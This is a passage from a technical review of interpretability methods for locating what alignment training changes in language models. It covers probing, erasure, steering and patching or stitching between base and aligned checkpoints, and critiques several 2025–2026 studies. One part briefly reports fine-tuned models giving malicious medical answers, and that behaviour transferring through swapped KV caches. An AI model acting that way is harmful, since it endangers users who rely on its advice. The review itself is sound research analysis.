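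Jiang then repeated the deletion until newly trained probes performed at chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The table shows four of the ten combinations, with losses scaled so that 100% means a fall to chance.

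| Task and model | Directions erased | Fresh probe afterwards | Chance | Performance lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 50% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 50% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 16.7% | 98.1% | 2.1% |

These losses show that a near-zero effect from deleting one direction can be badly misleading, but they are weaker evidence that the models needed the property. The LSTM (an older recurrent network) lost nearly all its performance while a newly trained probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's reasoning, that loss therefore cannot show that the model needed parity.

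The choice of layer also matters. In all four models in the table, the erasure was at the last layer, where only the output head remains. The head is normally linear apart from a rescaling, so if no linear probe can recover the answer, the head hardly can either, and a large loss is almost guaranteed. One of the Mamba runs is therefore puzzling, because the model still solved the task perfectly well after 23 deletions, when a fresh probe was at chance. Jiang interprets this as evidence that the model did not need the decodable information, but the fresh probe may have missed something.

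The bracket task is more informative here because the transformer's erasure was at its first layer, with three layers after it. Removing 32 directions reduced its performance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. But the erasure was incomplete, since a new probe was still right 31% of the time even after the removal of 100 directions, where chance is 9%. The transformer relied on the directions the probes had found, but it might have performed the task using other information about depth if it had been trained to.

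To compare layers, Jiang fine-tuned three pretrained models on the bracket task and deleted the probe's direction at each layer in turn. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Probe accuracy there | Costliest layer for deletion | Accuracy lost there, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 98.8% | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 99.0% | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
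| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 98.8% | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

In all three models, the layer where the deletion hurts performance most is well below the layer where the probe is most accurate. This is clearest in Mamba, where the same deletion at the probe's best layer lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The exact positions are uncertain, especially in Pythia-410M, where the variation between runs is larger than the average drop. This comparison also deletes only one direction per layer, so it measures how sensitive the model is to that direction, not where it needs information about the depth. Repeating the full erasure at every layer would give a better indication of where that information is needed, but Jiang's limit on the number of deletions was often too low for a complete erasure even at one layer of a pretrained model.

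Two technical mistakes can make a deletion look harmless. The first concerns probes trained on standardised activations. To use such a probe on the original activations, each weight has to be divided by the standard deviation of its dimension. This gives large weights to dimensions that barely vary, so deleting the probe's direction may remove almost nothing. In the pretrained Mamba model on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, while erasing 256 directions reduced it by 89%. The second mistake is to probe one vector and alter another. For some models, standard software returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, whereas an intervention usually changes them before it.

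### Steering where the answer cannot be read

A model can also use information that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the MLP in the next layer easily could. Chance accuracy from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is unavailable to the model, although Elazar and colleagues treat it as proof.

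In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for cases where steering works but reading fails, or the reverse. Nadaf steered with function vectors, which push a model to perform a task. Each vector was the average activation at the last token of prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average for prompts without examples. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming capitals, and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a base and an aligned version from each of three families. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if the model gave more than 10% correct answers with the vector. A task counted as decodable if the logit lens, applied to the unsteered model, put the right token among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer.

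Nadaf expected to find answers that could be decoded but not steered, but only three of the 72 combinations of task and model fit that pattern. Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. In the other ten, only steering worked. The most striking of these was the capitals task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, while the lens never found more than 5.6%.

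Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens score counted only one particular token in the first position. The 5.6% was at layer 32, the model's last, where the lens shows the model's next-token prediction. After steering, the highest lens reading at any layer was still only 7.8%. If that included the last layer, it is compatible with 88% correct answers only because the two scores measure different things.

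Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe on the activations to see whether they held the information in another form, with a control task to check for shortcuts. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in aligned Gemma 2 9B, it scored 91%, compared with 35% on the control task and 8% for the lens. Nadaf trained no linear probes, so it isn't clear that this information was encoded nonlinearly. A linear probe might have found it in directions that the output head doesn't read.

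The nonlinear probe also failed in five cases, but three of these involved naming an object's colour. There are so few colours that a probe can score well by always listing the common ones, and the control scored as high as the real probe. The test could barely detect information about colour, so these three failures are weak evidence that it was absent.

The difference in depth is more convincing, because it also appears where both methods work. For past tenses in aligned Llama, the best layer for steering was 13.8 on average, but the answer first became readable at layer 24. This makes sense if the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out. The lens detects an answer such as "Paris", whereas the vector adds something closer to "name the capital", which has to be present earlier. A researcher who steered at the layer where the answer is most readable would add the vector after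 most of the computation was done.

### When probes and patching agree

Probes can still help find a layer. They need only stored activations and a simple classifier, whereas an intervention requires running the model again for every layer tested. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to rely on the properties that were easiest to extract. A probe curve can also suggest where to start with an intervention that deletes or reverses information, since there is little to delete at a layer where the information has not yet appeared. A vector that adds information is not limited to layers where the information is already present, as the function vectors show.

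In some studies, the probe and the intervention even point to the same region. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied how models respond to features of language that are more common among women, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two versions, one with these features and one more direct. Requests with these features tended to get simpler and less formal replies.

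They then trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart. Accuracy peaked at 98.8% at layer 5. They also patched activations from one version into the other, layer by layer, and measured the change in next-token predictions as a KL divergence. The effect was largest in layers 0 to 7, and they concluded that the two methods converge on the early layers.

This agreement is fairly loose. The probe was already 96.2% accurate at layer 1 and stayed above 96% to the end of the network, so its peak at layer 5 is little reason to prefer that layer to layer 25. The patching effect was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7 and fell only to 5.4 by layer 22. It was largest at layers 0, 3, 4, 7 and 6, which don't include the probe's best layer, though the two methods' layer numbers may differ by one because the probes counted the token embeddings as layer 0. Patching also replaced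 everything that differed between the two versions, including their wording and length, so the effect can't be attributed to hedges and tag questions alone.

In the same study, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign the message with a typical man's or woman's name. A probe could identify the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy, again peaking at layer 5, but the name made no significant difference to the complexity of the replies. The probe's success is not surprising, because the model has to carry the name forward to sign the message. A researcher who saw only the probe results might have concluded that layer 5 was the place to correct a name bias, even though the replies showed no such bias.

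When a probe and patching do agree, it becomes less likely that the decodable information is an idle leftover, because changing the activations at that layer changes what the model does. It remains possible that the probe reads one part of the activation while the effect comes from another. A researcher can test this by patching only along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{other}} - h) \cdot \hat{w}\big)\,\hat{w}$$

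If patching only the probe's direction changes the output about as much as patching the whole activation, the probe has found a direction that matters. Even then, the model may not normally use that direction. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a patch changed the output as intended, but did so by activating an otherwise dormant pathway.

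## Swapping activations and layers between the two models

To test what alignment training changed, researchers run the base and aligned models on the same text and copy activations from one into the other. Since the text is identical, any change in the output must come from differences between the two models' weights. Erasing information from a single model can show that the model relies on it, but not that alignment training put it there.

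Patching usually involves only one model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that reads "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher copies activations from the second run into the first and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In a swap between models, the prompt stays the same and the model changes:

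1. Run the donor model on the text and store its activations.
2. Run the recipient model on the same text and record its output.
3. Run the recipient again, overwrite the chosen activations with the donor's, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the donor's.

Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of a refusing first word minus that of a complying one. The effect of the swap is then

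$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the recipient now scores the same as the donor. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale their results in this way for patches within one model. They prefer differences between logits to probabilities, which can hide components that work against the answer. If a refusal already has a probability of 0.1%, a component that makes it ten times less likely changes the probability by less than 0.1 points.

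### The two directions test different things

Copying aligned activations into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour there. Copying base activations into the aligned model tests whether the behaviour survives without the aligned versions. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Swapping one attention head at a time in only one direction can miss heads that cause refusal, whichever direction the researcher chooses. Suppose the aligned model refuses only when one head signals danger and another signals that the model is acting as an assistant. Copying either head's output into the base model doesn't produce a refusal, because the other signal is still missing, but copying the base version of either head into the aligned model stops the refusal. If each head is enough by itself, copying either one into the base model produces a refusal,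 but replacing only one in the aligned model changes nothing.

When a swap into the base model works, the activations are sufficient only together with the base model's remaining layers, which have to turn them into words. Swaps into the aligned model can understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what the model had lost, so only about 30% of the original component's contribution was visible.

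### Replacing the whole residual stream

Suppose a researcher replaces the base model's entire residual stream after layer $\ell$, at every token position, with the aligned model's. The later layers read only the stream, so nothing that the base model computed in its lower layers can still affect the output. The result is

$$\text{output} = B_{>\ell}\big(A_{\le \ell}(x)\big)$$

where $A_{\le \ell}$ is the aligned model up to layer $\ell$ and $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the base model. This is a stitched model, like the hybrids that Laubrock built to study judgments of AI authorship.

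$S(\ell)$ is the hybrid's score when the swap is made after layer $\ell$. A swap before the first layer replaces only the token embeddings, so $S(0)$ is close to the base model's score. After the last layer, only the final rescaling and the output head still belong to the base model, so the score is close to the aligned model's. The curve therefore goes from about the base model's score to about the aligned model's, whichever layers training changed. A high value at layer 20 shows only that the important changes happened at or before layer 20.

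The increments, $S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$, are more informative, because the two hybrids differ only in the weights of layer $\ell$. In the four-layer model from the discussion of late layers, training changed only the first layer, but the gap between the activations was widest at the fourth. Swapping in the trained model's value after layer 1 or any later layer gives the trained output of 5.4, so the whole increment correctly falls on layer 1.

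Each increment still depends on the layers around it. In the aligned-into-base curve, the layers below $\ell$ are aligned and those above are base, and the base-into-aligned curve reverses this. The table shows where a behaviour would appear or vanish in three simple cases.

| What training changed | Aligned into base: behaviour appears at | Base into aligned: behaviour vanishes at |
|---|---|---|
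| Layer 1 only | Layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| Layer 1 writes a signal and layer 3 learns to read it | Layer 3 | Layer 1 |
| Layers 1 and 3 each produce the behaviour alone | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |

If the two curves jump at different layers, training probably changed more than one layer, and the jumps may mark the first and last layers of the range that matters. A researcher who had only one curve could mistake either end of that range for the layer where alignment happened.

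This reasoning fails if the swap leaves out some positions. Suppose the researcher replaces the residual stream only at the prompt's tokens and then scores a response. The swapped activations can affect later tokens only through the attention blocks above the swap. A swap after the last layer therefore has almost no effect, because no attention blocks remain. A swap near the bottom also has little effect if the models have hardly diverged there. The curve can then peak in the middle layers simply because the activations already differ by that point and enough layers remain for the difference to affect the response.

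### A reported peak at layer 8

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used swaps between models to argue that alignment is concentrated in the middle of the network. The models were the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which have 16 layers, numbered from 0. The test material was 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which people had marked one response in each pair as better. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the score was the margin

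$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury replaced the activations of one layer at a time. Moving aligned activations into the base model raised the margin, mainly in a narrow range of middle layers. Early and late layers had little effect. Moving base activations into the aligned model changed little at any layer. A regression then selected layer 8.

The small effect in late layers is hard to reconcile with a swap of the whole stream. Let $T$ be the aligned model's margin minus the base model's. A full swap after the last layer should change the base model's margin by about $T$, and the reverse swap should change the aligned model's margin by about $-T$. If both changes are small, $T$ must be small, so the aligned model hardly favours the preferred responses more than the base model does. The middle-layer hybrids would then favour those responses much more strongly than either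 original model, so they can't have simply copied that preference from the aligned model.

If the swap instead covered only some positions, a peak in the middle may result from the design. Chaudhury does not specify the positions, so we can't tell from the curve whether layer 8 is special.

The regression is weaker evidence still. It predicts each pair's gain from the distances between the two models' activations at all 16 layers, using LASSO, a method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero:

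$$\min_w \|Y - Xw\|_2^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

Here $Y$ holds the gains from patching and $X$ the distances. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, meaning that pairs for which the two models differed more at that layer gained less from patching. Chaudhury nevertheless treats the coefficient as support for the location of the peak.

The coefficient is also tiny. Chaudhury standardised the distances but only centred the gains, so a distance one standard deviation above average predicts a gain 0.18 lower. The average gain from a swap at layer 9 was 160.3, so the coefficient is about a thousandth of that if both figures are in the same units.

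The other layers may still matter even though LASSO gave them coefficients of zero. The residual stream carries differences forward, so distances at neighbouring layers are usually strongly correlated. When two predictors contain nearly the same information, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other, and a slightly different sample of 80 pairs could reverse the choice.

A gain of 160 could also reflect differences in response length, because the formula adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response without correcting for length. If a swap damaged the model and lowered every token's log-probability by 1, the margin would rise by 160 for any pair whose rejected response was 160 tokens longer. Chaudhury's controls provide some reassurance, since replacing the activations with random noise should also make text less likely but had almost no effect on the margin. Dividing each response's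 log-probability by its length would still have been safer.

Chaudhury also claims that the effect is low-rank, meaning a few directions carry it. To test this, Chaudhury approximated the aligned model's activations with their four strongest components and patched in the approximation. The gain was 161.6, slightly more than with the full activations. According to the text, the four components account for about 15% of the variance, but the table for layer 9 lists a ratio of 0.986.

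If the table is right, the approximation is nearly a full copy and unsurprisingly works as well as one. If the text is right, the patch discarded 85% of the variance, presumably including much of what distinguishes one text from another, without reducing the gain. That would suggest the gain has little to do with the content of the responses. In either case, the components describe the aligned model's activations as a whole, not their difference from the base model's, so the result doesn't show that alignment changed only a few directions. A useful control would be to patch the base model with a four-component version of its own activations.

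In another test, the aligned model's activations for preferred responses raised the margin, and its activations for rejected responses lowered it. These activations contain information about the words of the response, so they could make those words more likely even if the base model had computed them.

The figures label the aligned model "DPO", while the method description refers to supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the comparison is between a base model and a finished instruct model, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the other stages.

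Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one pair of models and a small part of one dataset. Even in this model, the evidence gives little reason to intervene at layer 8. Repeating the swap at every position would be a good first step, because the curve should then end near the aligned model's own margin, and its increments would show which layers contributed.

### Swapping smaller parts

Other researchers replace much less than the whole stream. The result then depends on what they copy from the donor.

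| What the researcher copies | What a successful transfer locates |
|---|---|
| The output of an attention head | A head that passes the difference on, though it may originate in earlier layers |
| Stored keys and values | Token positions where changed processing matters, over all layers together |
| The weights of a head or neuron | A component in which training made part of the change |
| A few directions of an activation | The part of the activation that carries the difference at that layer |

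**Attention heads.** *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) describes an early example in which Prakash and colleagues (2024) patched attention-head outputs from fine-tuned models into a base model. They found that fine-tuning had improved a mechanism the base model already had for keeping track of entities. A head's output in a fine-tuned model depends on that model's earlier layers as well as the head's own weights, so the swap can't show whether training changed the head itself or only its input.

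**Keys and values.** Each attention block in a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. When the block processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much of each value to use. The model stores the keys and values in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache, so swapping it between the two models separates changes in how a model processes the prompt from changes in how it writes the answer.

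Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. The original models were already instruction-tuned, so the study does not compare base and aligned models as defined here. Most experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

Stylistic habits, such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred with the cache. The original model showed them when it generated its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the original model's cache. Harmful tendencies also transferred. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave malicious answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did on its own, but did so 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. New skills, such as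 turning sentences into a formal notation, generally did not transfer and seemed to depend on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

This pattern depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle varied the rate for the German task and first swapped the cache for every prompt token except the last. With the original model's cache, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German at learning rates up to 0.00001, but it still answered in German 64% of the time at 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. Throughout this range, the fine-tuned model's cache made the original model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore depend on the cache in one fine-tuned model but not in another, and testing only the fine-tuned cache in the original model would not have revealed this difference.

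They also extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. The largest shifts came at a few tokens, especially those of the system prompt and chat template and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example. A researcher can use this to choose which token positions to work at, but not which layer, because each swap covered the keys and values of all layers.

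Loos and Eberle cite work by Lin and colleagues (2026), who had instruction-tuned models generate text from their base models' caches. Most of the models tested became more harmful, so safe behaviour seems to depend at least partly on how the aligned model processes the prompt.

They also describe an experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu that does compare layers. Copying the original model's residual stream into a misaligned fine-tuned model, at the prompt's tokens only, reduced misalignment most when done at an early layer. An early swap alters the keys and values of nearly every layer above it, while a late swap alters those of only a few, so the result need not mean that training changed the early layers most.

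A researcher can also copy weights instead of activations. Zhao and colleagues swapped whole blocks of layers, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, swapped single attention heads and neurons (the individual units of an MLP). *Weight Patching* used base and instruct versions of three Llama models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and six instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas.

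They first computed a direction for each instruction, the average difference between the aligned model's activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. Adding this direction to the base model of Llama 3.2 3B restored the behaviour best in the middle-to-late layers, and they chose one of these as the "anchor" layer. For each component $c$, they then copied its aligned weights into the base model and measured

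$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with aligned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{aligned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the activation at the anchor layer and the instruction's direction. For comparison, they also kept the base weights and copied only the component's activations.

For the capital-letters instruction in the 3B model, activation swaps mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps mainly identified neurons in shallow layers. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, these neurons are the source of the instruction signal, the heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words.

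To support this account, they traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads. In the 3B model, the weight swaps had also found 35% of these neurons, averaged over the six instructions. However, both rankings are based on the same weight changes multiplied by a gradient, so neurons that training changed a lot are likely to rank high in both.

The neuron results also rely heavily on an approximation. Testing every neuron of the 13B model exactly took about 20 days of computing, whereas the gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but on only 49% in the 13B model. Sun and colleagues also kept only six instructions from the benchmark, because the directions they found for the others were too weak to use. The pattern may not hold for instructions that a single direction doesn't capture.

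Even with these limits, the study is relevant to the choice of layer. For one behaviour in one pair of models, adding a direction worked best in the middle-to-late layers, while activation swaps identified heads in the middle layers and weight swaps identified neurons in shallow layers. A researcher who assumed that training had introduced the behaviour at the best steering layer would have looked too late in the network.

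A swap can also replace only part of an activation, like the patch along a probe's direction described earlier, but using several directions instead of one.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) made such swaps between Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and versions of it fine-tuned to answer questions like "What month is four months after June?". Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers in these questions as positions on circles, which probes can read at layer 18. Fine-tuning made these circles sharper, which was a plausible explanation for the improvement.

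To test this, they copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model only along the directions that define the circles. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions did no better. By contrast, copying the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training had changed the representation that the probes found, but copying that change alone did little to improve the answers.

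Here, a large difference between the models was a better guide than a probe. That may be less true of alignment training, which changes much more than one narrow skill.

The result also doesn't show where the change originated. Todd and colleagues trained only one MLP, in layer 3 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the circles they examined were at layer 18, so any difference there originated in a much earlier layer.

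### Activations that the recipient never normally receives

The main objection to all these experiments is that a hybrid's behaviour may result from unfamiliar input to its layers rather than from how either model works. The base model's upper layers learned to process the output of its own lower layers, and an aligned model's activations may lie outside the range those layers normally receive.

Swapping only part of an activation can produce a vector that would be unusual in both models. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with activations that fill a disc. In a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that this can happen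 with almost any shape, and find that several common interventions move activations outside the usual range in practice.

Swapping in an activation unlike those the model normally produces is often harmless, because the later layers may ignore the unusual part of the vector. But it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one coordinate in the base model ranges from 0 to 3, and a rarely used circuit produces apologies whenever that coordinate exceeds 5. If alignment training raised the coordinate by 3 for unrelated reasons, swapping in an aligned activation could push it to 6 and make the base model apologise. The researcher would conclude that the swap had transferred refusal, although the aligned model refuses through a different mechanism.

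The way a prompt is disrupted before patching can also affect which layer looks important. Zhang and Nanda disrupted factual prompts in GPT-2 XL either by adding random noise to the name of the subject or by replacing it with another name. They then restored the original activations of a few neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which was two to five times higher than with a replaced name across different window sizes. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

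Researchers use several checks to answer the objection. The simplest is to replace the recipient model's activations with its own, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, there is a mistake in the code. But passing this test doesn't show whether another model's activations are in range for the recipient, so Chaudhury's null result on this test is weak support for the main finding.

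A random patch tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The size has to match because noise that is too weak will look harmless and noise that is too strong will break the model. Todd and colleagues matched the number of directions, and Sun and colleagues compared their chosen components with randomly selected ones. For alignment, the control model suggested earlier, fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, could be a stricter control donor, since its activations would be foreign to the recipient in much the same way as the original donor's.

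The hybrid should also still write coherently and do as well as before on tasks that the swap isn't supposed to affect. Loos and Eberle had another model rate the coherence of a sample of the answers, and the hybrids averaged 97 to 99 out of 100, about the same as the unpatched models. An automatic search for repetition found one serious exception. On the task of turning sentences into a formal notation, the fine-tuned models got stuck in loops in 17% to 41% of their answers when they used the original model's cache throughout. Some of the skill they seemed to lose in that condition was therefore probably due to general damage to their ability to generate text.

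A swap that gives the base model a specific new behaviour, while its answers to other questions stay the same, is stronger evidence than one that only removes a behaviour from the aligned model. An aligned model can stop refusing for many reasons, including damage so severe that it can't form a sentence. It is much harder to explain how damage could make a model answer in fluent German. But even a swap that adds a behaviour doesn't show whether the base model produces it in the same way as the aligned model.

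## A case followed with every method: judging AI authorship and negated statements

Most of the studies so far apply one or two methods to their own models, so when their results disagree about layers, the cause could be the methods, the models or the behaviour. Laubrock applied similarity scores, probes, stitching and patching to the same checkpoints on one task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The task suits this comparison because the correct answer is known and the evidence for it is in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts.

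Laubrock's paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. He can't share the texts from the authorship experiments, which are students' chat messages, confidential newspaper articles and copyrighted textbook summaries, so outsiders can't repeat those experiments on the same material. He added a second task, judging negated statements, partly because its data are public.

### Six pairs of models and three collections of texts

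The models were Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, each in a base and an aligned version. The texts were in German.

| Collection | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 61 | 239 |
| Segments of newspaper articles | 38 | 65 |
| Summaries of textbook chapters | 119 | 119 |

Each prompt showed a text and then asked whether a human had written it or an AI ("KI" in German) had generated it. Laubrock did not let the models write a reply. He compared the probabilities of the two possible answers,

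$$\mathrm{score} = \log P(\text{KI}) - \log P(\text{Mensch})$$

and averaged the score over both orders of the answer options. From the AUC of these scores he computed

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Chance is 0, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do. The highest possible value depends on the number of texts and is 3.73 for the textbook summaries.

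### Good probes and poor answers

Laubrock trained probes on activations at the prompt's last token and reports their $d'$ at two thirds of each model's depth. The table compares these probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies and with the models' own answers to the plain prompt.

| | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Word frequencies | 1.73 | AUC ≥ 0.99 | AUC ≥ 0.99 |
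| Answers, base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers, aligned models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes and the word frequencies both did well. For the chats, even a probe on the average input embedding reached 1.48, so the probes' success is no reason to prefer one layer to another.

Many of the answers were worse than chance. Aligned Qwen3 had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that the human text got the higher "AI" score in about three quarters of all pairs. A badly placed threshold can't cause this, because it doesn't change the ranking, and in Laubrock's data the ranking was wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces most of the gap between probes and answers to such a threshold. In its tests, the models ranked right and wrong statements well but said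 yes or no too readily, and correcting a single number raised a small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

One reason is that the signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments and applied to the chats had a median $d'$ of about −0.5 in the Gemma and Qwen models. A model that used the same signs for every text could therefore do well on one collection and fall below chance on another. In the chats, most aligned models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages were richer in verbs.

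When both models received the same plain prompt, the aligned model had a lower $d'$ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model pairs was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. When two other wordings of the prompt were included, the average change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording. The average decline therefore can't be assumed to hold for a particular model and collection.

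A change in $d'$ also often left the model's visible answers unchanged, because in 23 of 36 conditions it gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The weakness may be limited to small models. In a pilot test with commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the chats worse than chance, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90.

Checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo 2 and Apertus show that the decline on the textbook summaries occurred mainly during supervised fine-tuning. This stage took OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50 and Apertus from +0.43 to −0.04, and later stages changed little. Laubrock then compared the base and fine-tuned checkpoints of both models to find where in the models the change was.

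### The models differ most where the answer forms

In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, CKA between the base and post-trained checkpoints was 0.97 to 0.999 at the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across layers, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85. Post-training seems to change how the models form their answer but not how they process the text.

The high values are weak evidence by themselves because Laubrock used uncorrected CKA on 238 texts. By the approximation given earlier, unrelated noise with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.94. He notes that the contrast between the positions is more informative, but the upward bias could also differ between them. In Gemma 3, even the text tokens had median scores of only 0.80 to 0.83.

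Probe transfer supports the contrast. At the text tokens, a probe trained on one checkpoint and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 in $d'$, averaged over models. Many of these probes were at their maximum $d'$, where a small loss can't be detected. On the chats, the probes were below the maximum, and the largest loss for any model was 0.16. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Laubrock standardised each model's activations separately, so a constant offset between the models can't explain the loss.

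A researcher with only these results would probably look for the effect of training in the upper layers.

### Stitching points to the lower layers

Laubrock next built hybrids from the base and fine-tuned checkpoints. The table shows their $d'$ on the textbook summaries. Both models have 32 layers.

| Model | Base layers | Fine-tuned layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | All | None | +0.43 |
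| Apertus | None | All | −0.04 |
| Apertus | 1–8 | 9–32 | +0.59 |
| Apertus | 9–32 | 1–8 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | All | None | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | None | All | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | 1–16 | 17–32 | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 | 7–32 | 1–6 | −0.48 |

Each hybrid judged like the model that supplied its lower layers, which suggests that training did not act mainly on the upper layers. The change built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. Swapping only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks of the first 8 Apertus layers had partial effects.

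The exact numbers are less reliable than the direction. The first 8 fine-tuned layers moved the Apertus base model by −0.93, twice the whole difference between the two checkpoints, while the first fine-tuned layer alone moved it the other way, to +0.73. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two models they came from, so some of these effects must come from combining the two models' layers.

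As a control, Laubrock had the same kinds of hybrids judge simple facts, a task both checkpoints did about equally well. The hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the original models' range, so stitching doesn't damage judgment in general. But the fact judgments were far from chance. When a model barely separates two kinds of text, a small disturbance can easily reorder them, and Laubrock did not test a control task that was this close to chance.

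The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, paraphrasing the prompt turned the decline after post-training into a rise of 0.18. The effect located by the stitching experiment may therefore exist only with some wordings.

The results for the chats are more orderly, and every hybrid falls within the range of its two parent models. Replacing the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned model with base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning in Apertus, and replacing the first 4 removed most of it in OLMo 2. But in both cases, producing the effect in the base model took the first 16 fine-tuned layers, and the first 8 were not enough. One explanation is that layers in the first quarter write a signal that layers 9 to 16 have learned to use.

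### The positions after the text carry the difference

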